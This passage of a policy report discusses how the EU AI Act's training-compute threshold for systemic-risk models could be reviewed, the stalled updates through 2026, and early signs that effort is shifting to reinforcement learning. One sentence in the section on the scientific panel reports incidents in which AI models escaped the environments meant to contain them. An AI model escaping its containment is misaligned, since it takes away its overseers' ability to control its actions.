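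- Scheduled reviews give companies time to prepare, but may come too late, and companies may time their releases around them.
- Continuous assessment by a permanent expert body responds fastest, but needs skilled staff and makes it harder for companies to plan.

The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment. Reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Since the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for about a doubling. Training takes two to six months, so Erben and colleagues also want officials to publish the range they expect for the next threshold, and to change the threshold without warning only in an emergency.

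They named two developments that would undermine this system. Training methods could improve faster than training runs grow, which would force officials to lower the threshold. Or companies could keep reusing one pretrained model and improve it with later training that takes little compute, which would make compute thresholds ineffective. They saw no sign of the second in 2025, but it had begun in a mild form, since OpenAI went 14 months without a new base model. It seems to have eased only when larger runs returned in 2026.

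Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reprinted on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to change the training-compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in an existing law. In its online answers, the Commission adds that it could also introduce further thresholds, which would allow a second measure beside training compute.

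Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pressed the Commission for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

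By February 2026 the signals were mixed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the internal document that Bertuzzi had seen, lists the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. It lists the criteria for designation among the postponed items, which might still go ahead that year. If the Commission followed this order, it could raise the threshold before it had clear criteria for the models that would then fall below it.

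Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April. Bertuzzi expected tens more models to pass 10^25 within months. Enforcement began in August with the threshold unchanged. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the expert panel's work up to 23 November 2026. The panel had contributed questions to official requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after incidents in which models escaped the environments meant to contain them, and was planning work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The account mentions no new threshold or designation, and the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

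### Signs that effort is moving

Officials who watch only total training compute will notice a shift late, because the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely changes the total. The signs below appear earlier. Erben and colleagues propose the first, and the rest are inferences from the shifts of 2024 to 2026.

- **A model does unusually well for its reported compute.** R1 was such a model. Because estimates of compute from test scores are rough, officials might investigate only gaps of about fivefold or more.
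- **The best model doesn't come from the largest run.** GPT-5 was an example in 2025.
- **Companies release better products without a new pretraining run.** Officials could ask about this whenever a developer updates a model.
- **Later training takes a growing share of compute.** The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would show this directly, if developers listed pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation separately.
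- **Newer models gain more from large inference budgets than older ones did.** The UK AI Security Institute's tests found this across models released within a single year.

The split in computing power between training and inference would be another useful sign, but outsiders can't measure it reliably. Kumar and Manning cite one estimate that training took about 40% of AI compute in 2024 and another that it took 90%.

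When such signs appear, the next scheduled review might be six months away. Erben and colleagues would let officials call an extra review when circumstances change, and a law could name the signs that require them to call one. R1's results would have been enough to start an extra review in early 2025.
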